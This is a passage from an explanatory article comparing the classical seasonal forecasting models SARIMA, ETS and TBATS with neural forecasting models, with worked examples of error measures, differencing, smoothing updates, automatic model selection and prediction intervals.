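# SARIMA, ETS and TBATS compared with neural forecasting models: accuracy and interpretability on seasonal data

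## Seasonal series and how forecasts are scored

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or a region's hourly electricity demand, and forecasting predicts the values that come next. Many of the series that businesses and governments forecast are seasonal, meaning that a pattern of fixed length repeats, so each December looks like earlier Decembers. Statisticians built three families of models for such data. SARIMA (seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts from a series' past values, past changes and past forecast errors. ETS (error, trend, seasonal) estimates the level, growth and seasonal pattern and updates these estimates with every observation. TBATS extends this approach to seasons that are long, overlapping or not a whole number of time steps. Neural networks now compete with all three. The newest are pretrained,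 so developers train one large network on many series and users apply it to new ones, often without further training.

The accuracy and interpretability of seasonal forecasts matter financially because forecasts feed inventory control, production planning and finance. *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a neural forecasting network of that name, puts the value of each point of accuracy at millions of dollars in many cases. Models also differ in running time. In *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, the pretrained network Chronos-2 took a median of 0.8 seconds per 100 series, compared with 149 seconds for a combination of four statistical models, though the Chronos-2 figure assumes a graphics processor and excludes pretraining. A more accurate forecast is not always more valuable. *Error measures*, a chapter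 of a textbook on demand forecasting, describes two forecasts that lead to the same production plan because of logistical limits, so the more accurate one adds no value.

### Terms

The seasonal period, written *m*, is the number of observations in one full cycle: 4 for quarterly data with a yearly pattern, 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern, and 24 for hourly data with a daily pattern. Hourly data can have a second period of 168, the number of hours in a week. A trend is a slow rise or fall underneath the seasonal pattern. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that neither seasonality nor trend has a precise formal definition. In practice, analysts estimate both by smoothing. For seasonality, they smooth over observations from the same point in the cycle, such as all the Mondays or all the Decembers.

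The forecast origin is the last observation available to the forecaster, and the horizon, *h*, is how many steps ahead the forecast reaches. M4, a 2018 contest on 100,000 series, used horizons of 8 steps for quarterly data, 18 for monthly and 48 for hourly (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019, *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*).

Univariate forecasting predicts a series only from its own past values, though Hewamalage and colleagues also use the term for models that include outside variables. A local model is fitted to one series, so a retailer with 10,000 products fits 10,000 models. A global model shares one set of parameters across many series, but it is still univariate if it predicts each product's sales only from that product's history. SARIMA, ETS and TBATS are local models, while neural forecasting models are usually global.

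A point forecast is a single number, while an interval forecast is a range with a probability attached. A 95% interval should contain the outcome about 95 times in 100. The ends of the range are quantile forecasts. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome should fall below nine times in ten.

### A worked example

The series below is quarterly, so *m* = 4. At the end of year 2, the forecaster predicts the four quarters of year 3, a horizon of 4.

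| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 120 | 90 | 130 |
| Year 2 | 104 | 126 | 92 | 138 |
| Year 3, seasonal naive forecast | 104 | 126 | 92 | 138 |
| Year 3, seasonal naive plus growth | 109 | 131 | 97 | 143 |
| Year 3, outcome | 110 | 130 | 96 | 144 |

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season a year earlier. Its errors are 6, 4, 4 and 6, an average of 5. For year 2, its errors would have been 4, 6, 2 and 8, also an average of 5. All four values rose from year 1 to year 2, so the average increase was 5. Adding 5 to each seasonal naive forecast reduces every error to 1.

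A forecast that ignored the season and repeated the last value, 138, would have been off by 21 on average, so it is an easy benchmark to beat on this series. Hewamalage and colleagues complain that papers at leading machine learning conferences still test new networks on seasonal data against non-seasonal benchmarks, and they recommend the seasonal naive forecast as the minimum benchmark.

### Error measures

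An average error of 5 is small for a product that sells thousands and large for one that sells ten. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) deals with this by dividing the forecast's average error by the average error of a naive rule on the past data. Hyndman and Koehler proposed it in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006). In its seasonal form, with *T* past observations, outcomes *y* and forecasts *ŷ*, it is

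$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+h}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

In the example, the denominator is 5, so seasonal naive scores 5/5 = 1.0 and the growth rule scores 1/5 = 0.2. MASE is low when errors are small relative to how much the series usually changes from one year to the next. Errors of the same size count equally whether the forecast is too high or too low.

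MASE figures from different papers are often not comparable, because the denominator varies. Hewamalage and colleagues define it with the previous value instead of the value one season back. Oreshkin and colleagues print a formula whose denominator runs over the test period as well as the past. The M4 organisers used only past data, but they set *m* to 1 for weekly and daily series (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020, *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*), so the denominator was not seasonal for those series. A competitive method can score above 1, because the numerator covers forecasts several steps ahead, while the usual denominator covers only one-step forecasts, which are easier. *Error measures* cites competitive methods that scored 1.38 on monthly data. MASE breaks down when a series barely changes, because the denominator then approaches zero.

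The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the outcome and the forecast:

$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{200}{h}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+h}\frac{|y_t-\hat y_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat y_t|}$$

Seasonal naive has an sMAPE of 4.3% on the example and the growth rule 0.85%. Despite its name, sMAPE is not symmetric. Against an outcome of 10, a forecast of 9 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 11 scores 9.5%, so the measure favours forecasts that run high. When the outcome is zero, every non-zero forecast scores 200%, whether it is 1 or 1,000. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026), a study on monthly M4 series, drops sMAPE partly because the forecast that minimises it is not the mean, the median or any other standard summary of the possible outcomes.

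M4 ranked its entries on the overall weighted average (OWA), which combines both measures:

$$\text{OWA}=\frac12\left[\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right]$$

Naive2, a simple benchmark, tests each series for seasonality, divides out any seasonal pattern it finds, repeats the last adjusted value and multiplies the pattern back in. Its OWA is 1 by construction. *Neural forecasting at scale* (2021) interprets an OWA of 0.90 as a forecast 10% better than Naive2 on average, which could mean 10% on both measures or 15% on one and 5% on the other. OWA measures improvement over a modest benchmark, and half of it comes from sMAPE, which favors high forecasts.

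Quantile forecasts need a score that treats the two directions differently on purpose. The pinball loss, or quantile loss, for quantile level *q* is, in the version that Shchur and colleagues use,

$$\rho_q(y,\hat y)=\begin{cases}2(1-q)(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y<\hat y\\ 2q\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y\ge\hat y\end{cases}$$

In the first quarter of year 3, the outcome was 110. A 0.9-quantile forecast of 115 has a loss of 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1, and a forecast of 105 has a loss of 2 × 0.9 × 5 = 9. The second loss is larger because the outcome should rarely exceed this quantile. At *q* = 0.5 the loss equals the absolute error. Dividing by the MASE denominator makes the loss comparable across series. M4 scored 95% intervals similarly, by adding the interval's width to forty times any distance by which the outcome falls outside it, so lower scores are better. For the outcome of 110, an interval from 100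 to 115 scores 15, and one from 112 to 118 scores 6 + 80 = 86. Counting how often intervals contain the outcome is not enough, because a forecaster can reach 80% with four enormous intervals and one tiny one.

The skill score summarises many tasks in one number. For *R* tasks, with the model's error *E* and a baseline's error *B* on each,

$$S=1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_r}{B_r}\right)^{1/R}$$

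On the quarterly series, the growth rule has a skill score of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 against seasonal naive. If its error on a second task were five times the baseline's, the two ratios, 0.2 and 5, would multiply to 1, and the score over both tasks would be 0. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that one very bad result cannot dominate the score. Because the score measures proportional gains, halving a tiny error counts as much as halving a large one.

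### Why the best forecast depends on the measure

Suppose next month's sales are equally likely to be 2, 3 or 10. The median is 3 and the mean is 5. Forecasting the median gives absolute errors of 1, 0 and 7, a total of 8, while forecasting the mean gives 3, 2 and 5, a total of 10. The mean does better on squared errors, which total 38, compared with 50 for the median.

Raising a forecast by a small amount increases the absolute error by that amount for every outcome below the forecast and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above. The expected absolute error is therefore lowest at the median, where half the probability lies on each side. With squared errors, each outcome's effect is proportional to its distance from the forecast, and these effects balance at the mean. If the distribution is symmetric, the mean and median coincide, so both measures favor the same forecast.

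When data are skewed, the choice of error measure can change which forecast ranks first. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the true mean each day and forecast it, while another always forecast 0.05. The mean forecast had the lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). Forecasting the true median each day gave an absolute error of 0.86. Slow-moving products have the same problem. If a shop sells none of an item in most weeks, always forecasting zero minimises the absolute error, and therefore MASE too.

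Comparisons can also be unfair when models are trained on a different error measure from the one used to score them. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that rank models on absolute error but train only their own model to minimise it, while training all the competitors to minimise squared error. It is less clear how much this distorts results in practice, since they also cite Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021), who found that the mismatch made an insignificant difference to final accuracy.

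### Testing on the past and forecasting in advance

The growth rule's MASE of 0.2 comes from four errors at a single origin, all in one year that may have suited the rule. Rolling-origin testing makes the score depend less on any one period by averaging over several origins. The forecaster picks an early origin, fits the model to the data up to that point, forecasts *h* steps and scores them, then moves the origin forward and repeats. Castle and colleagues did this with a few simple methods on the yearly series of M4 and its predecessor M3, and the ranking of the methods changed with the stretch of data.

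The training window can grow with each step or keep a fixed length and drop the oldest data. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, uses a growing window because some of its series are short. An example in *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a paper on a family of forecasting software, has three origins with 28-day horizons, and the testers re-estimated every model and recomputed the MASE denominator at each origin. Short series limit these choices. On the quarterly data, the growth rule cannot forecast from the end of year 1 because it needs two years of data to measure growth. Forecasters normally refit ETS and ARIMA at every origin, but they tend to feed new observations to a trained neural network and retrain it only occasionally.

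A rolling-origin test imitates real forecasting only if the model receives no information from after the origin. This is easy to ensure with a local model but harder with a pretrained one, because its developers gathered the training data before the test and may have included values that the test treats as the future. Machine learning researchers call this leakage. Leakage can also be indirect. A network trained on other shops' sales from 2020 has learned from the pandemic's effect on sales, which no forecaster knew in January of that year, even if the test series was never in the training data.

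Competitions partly prevent researchers from tuning models to the test data. M4 ended on 31 May 2018, and the organisers released the outcomes on 4 July, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, so no entrant could adjust a model after seeing them. Since then, anyone testing a model on M4 has had access to the outcomes. When Oreshkin and colleagues tested N-BEATS on M4 in 2019, only their own discipline kept the outcomes out of their design choices. Information could also leak during the contest, because the values to forecast were already in the past and the series covered different, undisclosed periods, so one series could include the period to be forecast in another. The only complete protection is to forecast values that nobody has yet recorded.

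### Three meanings of interpretability

People call a forecasting model interpretable for at least three different reasons, and a model can qualify on one and fail on another.

One kind of interpretability is that a person can read a model's parameters. Simple exponential smoothing, the most basic relative of ETS, has a single smoothing parameter α between 0 and 1. The latest observation gets weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the next α(1 − α)², and so on. When α = 1, the forecast is the last value. As α falls, older observations count for more, and Agathangelou and colleagues describe the simple average of the whole history as the opposite extreme. Someone who knows that α is 0.9 knows how quickly the weights shrink for older observations.

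A model can also be interpretable if its forecast splits into named parts. The growth rule's forecast of 109, for example, is 104 from last year plus 5 of growth. One version of N-BEATS offers the same kind of split by adding a trend to a seasonal part. One group of layers produces the trend and can output only a smooth curve, while another produces the seasonal part and can output only a sum of sine and cosine waves. A planner can plot both parts but can't interpret the weights of the neural network layers that compute the curves' coefficients.

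The last is an explanation that an analyst computes afterwards for a fully opaque model. The analyst might raise one past value by 1, run the model again and record how the forecast changes. On the growth rule, raising the first quarter of year 2 by 1 lifts the forecast for the first quarter of year 3 by 1.25 and each of the other three by 0.25, which the rule's formula confirms. A large network has no such formula to check against, so researchers have to test the explanation methods.

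## How SARIMA and ETS model a seasonal series

The growth rule in the quarterly example repeats last year's value and adds the average growth between the two years. SARIMA and ETS refine that idea by estimating from the data how much weight to give recent observations. SARIMA subtracts earlier values to remove the trend and the season, models what is left, and then reverses the subtraction to produce a forecast. ETS models the trend and the season directly.

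### Differencing

SARIMA is the seasonal form of ARIMA, a family of models that George Box and Gwilym Jenkins turned into a systematic method for business and economic data in the 1970s (Nau, 2014, *Introduction to ARIMA models*). *Time Series Analysis* (Box, Reinsel and Jenkins, 2008), the fourth edition of their textbook, develops the general theory first and then applies the same tools to seasonal data.

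Those tools need a stationary series. UNM's lecture slides *ARIMA models* describe such a series as roughly horizontal, with constant variance and no patterns that are predictable in the long term. Sales that grow every year and peak every December are not stationary. Differencing fixes this by replacing each value with its change from an earlier value. A first difference is the change since the previous observation, $y_t-y_{t-1}$, and a seasonal difference is the change since the same season one cycle earlier, $y_t-y_{t-m}$.

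In the quarterly example, the seasonal differences for year 2 are 4, 6, 2 and 8. Each one compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, which removes the seasonal swing but leaves the growth of about 5 a year. Taking first differences of these four numbers gives 2, −4 and 6, which have no obvious trend. The two rounds of differencing have reduced eight observations to three, which is too few to estimate a model, so a real application would need several more years of data.

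### Past values and past errors

An autoregressive (AR) term predicts the differenced series from its own earlier values. If the coefficient φ is 0.6 and the latest value is 10 above average, the next three forecasts are 6, 3.6 and about 2.2 above average, and the effect keeps fading without ever reaching zero.

A moving-average (MA) term uses past forecast errors instead. The error $\varepsilon_t$ is the observation minus the forecast that the model made one step earlier. With a single MA term of 0.6 and a latest error of 10, the next forecast for the differenced series rises by 6, and later ones do not change at all. (The name is confusing, since nothing here is an average in the everyday sense.)

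Seasonal AR and MA terms work in the same way but look back a whole cycle. A model can have both seasonal and non-seasonal terms. Penn State's *4 Seasonal Models* gives the example of monthly cooling fan sales, where sales in the previous month or two and sales in the same month last year may both help the forecast.

The notation SARIMA(*p*,*d*,*q*)(*P*,*D*,*Q*)*m* counts these parts. There are *p* autoregressive terms, *d* first differences and *q* moving-average terms, and the capital letters count the same things at the seasonal lag. With the backshift operator *B*, which shifts a series back one step so that $By_t=y_{t-1}$, Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, write the whole model as

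$$\Phi(B^m)\,\phi(B)\,(1-B^m)^D(1-B)^d\,y_t=c+\Theta(B^m)\,\theta(B)\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\phi(B)=1-\phi_1B-\dots-\phi_pB^p$ and $\theta(B)=1+\theta_1B+\dots+\theta_qB^q$, and Φ and Θ have the same form in $B^m$. The constant *c* allows steady growth, and the errors are independent with mean zero and constant variance.

Gu (2024) explains in *Seasonal Models* that a seasonal ARIMA model is a long ARIMA model with few free coefficients, because its seasonal and non-seasonal parts multiply. Monthly SARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1) uses lags of up to 13 months but estimates only two coefficients besides the error variance. Sign conventions differ between books. Gu writes the MA part as $1-\theta B$, so a coefficient of 0.4 in those notes is −0.4 here.

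### One SARIMA forecast by hand

SARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1) has a nickname, the airline model, because Box and Jenkins's textbook popularised it as a description of the logarithms of monthly airline passenger numbers, according to the lecture notes *SARIMA = Seasonal ARIMA*. For quarterly data it is

$$(1-B)(1-B^4)\,y_t=(1+\theta B)(1+\Theta B^4)\,\varepsilon_t$$

Multiplying out both sides and moving the past values to the right gives

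$$y_t=y_{t-1}+y_{t-4}-y_{t-5}+\varepsilon_t+\theta\varepsilon_{t-1}+\Theta\varepsilon_{t-4}+\theta\Theta\varepsilon_{t-5}$$

The forecast for the first quarter of year 3 starts from three past values. These are 138 for the last quarter of year 2, 104 for the first quarter of year 2, and 130 for the last quarter of year 1, which give 138 + 104 − 130 = 112. This is the same as taking last year's first quarter, 104, and adding the latest year-on-year growth, 138 − 130 = 8. The growth rule added the average growth of 5, so this starting point relies much more on a single quarter.

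The error terms correct for that. Suppose θ = −0.4 and Θ = −0.5, and the model's errors were +2 last quarter, −1 four quarters ago and 0 five quarters ago. The corrections are −0.4 × 2 = −0.8 and −0.5 × (−1) = +0.5, and the forecast is 112 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 111.7. The future error $\varepsilon_t$ is unknown, so the forecaster sets it to its average, zero.

The negative coefficients reduce how much of each past forecast error carries into the new forecast. Last quarter's 138 was 2 above its forecast, and the figure of 112 includes that whole error. Subtracting 0.8 keeps only 60% of it. Similarly, 104 was 1 below its forecast, and adding 0.5 treats half of that shortfall as a one-off.

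To forecast the second quarter of year 3, the forecaster uses the first-quarter forecast of 111.7 because the actual value is not yet known. This gives 111.7 + 126 − 104 = 133.7 before corrections. The forecaster repeats this process for later quarters, one at a time.

The coefficients in this example are realistic. Stoffer's *ARIMA Models in R* fits the model to the logged airline data and gets estimates of −0.40 and −0.56, with standard errors of 0.09 and 0.07. Adding an AR term helped little, since its estimate was 0.20 with a standard error of 0.25.

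### Level, trend and season in ETS

Exponential smoothing began as a method for stock control. According to Gardner's review of *exponential smoothing*, Charles Holt developed versions for trends and seasons in the 1950s with support from the US Office of Naval Research, and they became widely known when Peter Winters tested them on real data. The method is still often called Holt-Winters. In *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages* (1960), Winters aimed to produce routine forecasts for thousands of products with little computing time and storage. For a monthly series, the method needs to store only 14 numbers: a level, a trend and 12 seasonal values.

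In this form exponential smoothing was a recipe for point forecasts, with no probabilities attached. Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2000), in *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods*, matched each method in an extended range to a statistical model that gives the same forecasts, which made it possible to compute likelihoods and prediction intervals. ETS is the name for these models. The three letters in brackets give the type of error, trend and season, so ETS(A,A,A) is additive in all three:

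$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_t&=y_t-(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}+s_{t-m})\\
\ell_t&=(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1})+\alpha\varepsilon_t\\
s_t&=s_{t-m}+\gamma\varepsilon_t\\
b_t&=b_{t-1}+\beta\varepsilon_t
\end{aligned}$$

In the first equation, the bracketed sum of level, trend and season is the forecast, and the error is the observed value minus the forecast. Each of the other equations adds a share of this error to an old estimate. The shares α, β and γ are the smoothing weights.

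Suppose that at the end of year 2 the level is 116, the trend is 1 per quarter and the seasonal value for first quarters is −10. The forecast is 116 + 1 − 10 = 107. The actual value is 110, so the error is 3. With weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the update is as follows.

| State | Before | Correction | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 116 + 1 = 117 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 117.9 |
| Trend | 1 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 1.3 |
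| First-quarter season | −10 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | −9.4 |

If the seasonal value for second quarters is +10, the next forecast is 117.9 + 1.3 + 10 = 129.2. The error also raises the forecast for the first quarter of year 4 from 116 + 5 × 1 − 10 = 111 to 117.9 + 4 × 1.3 − 9.4 = 113.7. Nearly half of the 2.7 increase comes from the trend, because a small change in slope adds up over four quarters.

A weight of zero switches off the correction, so with α = 0 the level never responds to errors, and with γ = 0 the seasonal pattern stays fixed for the whole series. The forecasts also depend on the starting values of the recursion. Older software set these by a rule of thumb, but Hyndman and Khandakar recommend estimating them together with the weights and find that this often gives substantially better forecasts.

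The number of seasonal values becomes a problem when the cycle is long. Hourly data with a weekly pattern need 168 of them, and TBATS addresses this problem among others.

### Multiplicative seasons and damped trends

Additive seasonality adds a fixed amount to the level for each season. If a shop's level is 100 and its December value is +50, it sells 150 in December. If the level grows to 200, the December forecast is 250. With multiplicative seasonality, the December value is a factor of 1.5, and the forecast is 300. Many sales series look more multiplicative, with seasonal swings that grow with the business. For ETS with a multiplicative season, the forecast is $(\ell_t+hb_t)$ times the seasonal factor, and the model divides each observation by that factor before updating the level.

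Errors can be multiplicative too, meaning they are expressed as a share of the forecast. With the same smoothing weights, additive and multiplicative errors give the same point forecasts but different prediction intervals, as section 8.5 of the current edition of *Forecasting: Principles and Practice* explains. Multiplicative errors suit only data that stay above zero. Hyndman and Khandakar warn that models with additive errors and a multiplicative season can run into division by zero.

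A damped trend flattens out as the horizon grows. A damping parameter φ between 0 and 1 shrinks the trend *b* at every step, so after *h* steps the trend has added $(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)\,b$ to the level instead of $hb$. With a trend of 1 per quarter and φ = 0.9, the forecast rises by 7.9 over 20 quarters, compared with 20 for an undamped trend, and can never rise by more than φ/(1 − φ) = 9.

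The current textbook edition has 18 ETS models, which combine two types of error, three types of trend (none, additive and damped) and three types of seasonality (none, additive and multiplicative). Hyndman and Khandakar count 30 because they also include trends that grow by a percentage, though their software leaves these out by default.

### Where the two families overlap

Simple exponential smoothing has only a level, and a few lines of algebra turn it into an ARIMA model. Since $y_t=\ell_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$ and $\ell_{t-1}-\ell_{t-2}=\alpha\varepsilon_{t-1}$, the first difference is

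$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\alpha\varepsilon_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{t-1}=\varepsilon_t+(\alpha-1)\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

Simple exponential smoothing is equivalent to ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = α − 1. An MA coefficient of −0.4 therefore corresponds to a smoothing weight of 0.6, which is why the airline model kept 60% of last quarter's forecast error.

The other additive ETS models can be rewritten as ARIMA models in a similar way. OTexts' *8.10 ARIMA vs ETS*, from the 2018 edition of the textbook, lists the equivalent pairs, and SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* gives the exact coefficients for the model with seasonality but no trend.

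| ETS model | ARIMA form | Moving-average coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| ETS(A,N,N), level only | (0,1,1) | α − 1 |
| ETS(A,A,N), with trend | (0,2,2) | α + β − 2 and 1 − α |
| ETS(A,N,A), with season | (0,1,*m*+1)(0,1,0)*m* | α − 1 at lag 1, γ − 1 at lag *m*, 1 − α − γ at lag *m* + 1 |
| ETS(A,A,A), with both | (0,1,*m*+1)(0,1,0)*m* | *m* + 1 coefficients fixed by α, β and γ |

The restrictions are tight. The quarterly ETS(A,A,A) example, with weights 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, is an ARIMA model with five MA coefficients: −0.6, 0.1, 0.1, −0.7 and 0.5. Fitting the ARIMA form directly means estimating all five separately, while ETS derives them from the three weights. Having fewer parameters to estimate helps on a short series, as long as the restrictions are roughly right.

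The airline model, the most popular SARIMA model, is close to ETS(A,N,A) but generally has no exact ETS equivalent. Its moving-average coefficient at lag *m* + 1 is the product of the other two, (α − 1)(γ − 1), whereas the ETS(A,N,A) coefficient at that lag is 1 − α − γ. The two are equal only when α or γ is zero.

Each family also includes many models that the other lacks, so the common belief that ARIMA is more general is mistaken. Multiplicative ETS models have no ARIMA form, though SARIMA can often come close if the series is first log-transformed, which makes a multiplicative season additive. Every ETS model is non-stationary, while ARIMA includes stationary models, which always return to a fixed mean. Hyndman and Khandakar describe exponential smoothing as based on the belief that the world is non-stationary.

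### What linearity rules out

A fitted SARIMA model is linear because its forecast is a weighted sum of past observations, plus a constant if there is one, and the weights don't depend on the observed values. Past errors are themselves weighted sums of past observations, so including them keeps the forecast linear. In the airline example, raising last quarter's sales by 1 raises the next forecast by 0.6, whether sales were unusually high or low. Additive ETS is also linear. Multiplicative ETS is not, because a higher level raises the December forecast by more than the January one, but it allows only this kind of interaction. The full automatic procedure is never strictly linear, since a change in the data can also change the estimated weights or the choice of model.

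Fixed weights work poorly when a series jumps to a new level and stays there. Suppose a shop's daily customer count rises by 50 overnight, and the model has only a level, with α = 0.3. After one observation at the new level, the forecast is still 35 too low, and after five it is 8.4 too low. Setting α = 0.9 would close the gap almost immediately, but the forecast would then follow random noise in ordinary periods, because the same α applies throughout.

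Growth that levels off is also hard to forecast. The number of households with a broadband connection, for example, rises quickly and then slows as it approaches a ceiling. An undamped trend eventually exceeds that ceiling. A damped trend flattens, but how much further it rises depends on the latest slope and φ, neither of which shows where the ceiling is.

Seasonal patterns can also interact with other factors. In hourly electricity data, for example, the evening peak may be high on cold weekdays and almost absent on warm Sundays. A SARIMA model with a period of 24 puts the same weight on yesterday's 6 p.m. value on a Monday as on a Saturday. It can't learn that Sunday's values predict Monday's poorly, so its Monday forecasts repeat the same error every week.

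*Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) simulates two of these cases, a sudden jump of ten times the noise and a curve that levels off, along with intermittent demand. Neither classical family describes any of these three processes correctly. A linear model can still do well on such data by accident or by adapting quickly, so experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy is lost in practice.

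### How software chooses the model

Analysts originally chose the orders *p*, *d*, *q*, *P*, *D* and *Q* by looking at plots. This does not work for a company that has to forecast a thousand products every month and has nobody trained to do it. Hyndman and Khandakar's algorithm automates the choice, and most current software follows it. For seasonal data, it works as follows.

1. The program decides whether to take a seasonal difference, using the Canova-Hansen test, which checks whether the seasonal pattern changes enough over time to need one. If the pattern looks stable, *D* = 0 and seasonal AR and MA terms handle the season.
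2. It tests the resulting series for a unit root, the property that makes shocks last for ever and first differences necessary. If the KPSS test finds one, the program takes a first difference and tests again until the result is no longer significant. The number of differences is *d*.
3. It fits four starting models: (2,*d*,2)(1,*D*,1), (1,*d*,0)(1,*D*,0), (0,*d*,1)(0,*D*,1) and one with no AR or MA terms at all. With *d* = *D* = 1, the third is the airline model. The program keeps the one with the lowest AIC.
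4. It tries up to 17 neighbours of this model, for example by changing one order by 1, changing *p* and *q* together, or adding or dropping the constant. Whenever a neighbour has a lower AIC, the search moves there and starts again.
5. When no neighbour is better, the search ends. The program rejects models that are close to unstable or that it has trouble fitting.

The tests in steps 1 and 2 start by assuming that the series needs no differencing. Many other unit-root tests start by assuming the opposite. Hyndman and Khandakar avoid those tests because they lead to too much differencing, which harms forecasts and widens prediction intervals. For instance, differencing pure noise doubles its variance. Hyndman and Khandakar also note that the econometrician David Hendry has argued the contrary.

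The stepwise search is a shortcut that fits only a small part of the possible models and may miss the best one. There are 480 possible models even if *p* and *q* run only from 0 to 3, and *P* and *Q* from 0 to 1. The documentation in *R/newarima2.R*, the source code of the R function, advises users with only one series to switch the shortcuts off. CRAN's *Forecasting Models for Tidy Time Series*, the manual for the newer R package, describes another shortcut, in which the program uses an approximate fit during the search if a series has more than 150 observations or a period above 12.

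ETS has few enough models to try them all, so the program fits every one that suits the data. For each model, it chooses the weights and starting values that make the observed series most likely. It then picks the model with the lowest AIC.

The AIC, Akaike's information criterion, is $-2\log L+2k$, where *L* is the likelihood and *k* the number of estimated parameters. Lower is better, so an extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself. The software now mostly uses AICc, which adds a correction for short series of *T* observations:

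$$\text{AICc}=-2\log L+2k+\frac{2k(k+1)}{T-k-1}$$

The small-sample correction in AICc can be very large. Monthly ETS(A,A,A) has 17 parameters: three weights, a starting level and trend, 11 free seasonal values and the error variance. With eight years of data the correction is 7.8, but with two years it is 102, and a seasonal model will hardly ever be selected. Ebrahim and colleagues found that falling back on non-seasonal models caused the worst failures of the classical methods in their simulations.

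AICc cannot be used to choose between ARIMA and ETS, because the two compute the likelihood differently. It also cannot compare ARIMA models with different amounts of differencing, which is why the program first chooses *d* and *D* with tests. An analyst has to compare the two families on held-back data instead. An example on OTexts fits both to 80 quarters of Australian cement production and tests them on the following 25. The selected SARIMA model, (1,0,1)(2,1,1)4 with drift, had a slightly lower squared error on the training data, but ETS(M,N,M) had the lower MASE on the test data, 1.05 against 1.15. This comparison covers one series and one forecast origin, so it shows only that a better fit does not guarantee a better forecast.

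Hyndman and Khandakar report Hyndman's suggestion that the larger number of ARIMA models can harm forecasts, because searching among more candidates adds uncertainty.

### Prediction intervals

Both families produce intervals from the size of their own past errors. The model assumes that future errors will be independent draws from a normal distribution with the same variance, and works out how they will build up. For ETS(A,A,A), the variance of the forecast error at horizon *h* is

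$$\sigma_h^2=\sigma^2\Big(1+\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}c_j^2\Big),\qquad c_j=\alpha+\beta j+\gamma\,[\,j\text{ is a multiple of }m\,]$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Each $c_j$ says how much of a surprise is still present *j* steps later. In the quarterly example, with weights 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 and an error standard deviation of 2, the 95% interval is ±3.9 for the next quarter, ±5.2 for four quarters ahead and ±8.8 for eight. SARIMA uses the same formula with different $c_j$. For stationary ARIMA models the interval stops widening after a while, since the series always returns to its mean.

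Most models with multiplicative parts have no such simple formula, but the program can estimate the interval by simulation. It draws a random error for each future step, runs the model's equations forward to get one possible future, and repeats this thousands of times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results at each step are the ends of the 95% interval. Hyndman and Khandakar point out that simulation gives the full distribution of outcomes, which is useful for stock decisions because too much stock and too little stock have different costs.

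The choice of model can change the prediction interval more than the forecast. Hyndman and Khandakar applied automatic ETS and ARIMA methods to 55 years of US electricity generation. For the first year ahead, ETS forecast 3,900 billion kilowatt-hours and ARIMA 3,969. But the 95% interval for the tenth year ran from 3,012 to 5,730 under ETS and from 4,295 to 4,887 under ARIMA, so the ETS interval was more than four times as wide. The selected ETS model had multiplicative errors, which grow with the level, and a trend that could keep changing, while the ARIMA model had errors with constant variance and a fixed drift. Neither interval allows for the possibility that the program chose the wrong model.

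Intervals like these are usually too narrow. Rob Hyndman, in R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, reports that 95% intervals from ETS models contained 71% to 87% of the outcomes in one of his studies. He lists four sources of uncertainty: the random errors, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process will continue as before. Standard intervals account only for the first. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, notes that models usually forecast new data less accurately than they fit old data, so their errors on old data usually understate their forecast errors.

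The blog post *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) reports a test on series simulated from an ARIMA(1,1,1) process, with models fitted to 90 observations and used to forecast the next 10. When the program was given the correct orders, the prediction intervals contained slightly fewer outcomes than they should have. They did worse when the program had to select the orders, which is the relevant case because real users never know the correct ones.

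### What an analyst can read from each model

A fitted ETS model is a short description of the series. For quarterly car production in the UK from 1977 to 2005, Hyndman and Khandakar's program selected ETS(A,N,A), which has no trend. The starting level was 314,000 cars a quarter, and the seasonal values were about +26,000, +21,000, −45,000 and −2,000. A manager can see from these values that production falls by tens of thousands of cars in the third quarter of each year. The seasonal weight γ was 0.0001, so the seasonal pattern hardly changed in 28 years. The level weight α was 0.62, so the level moved quickly.

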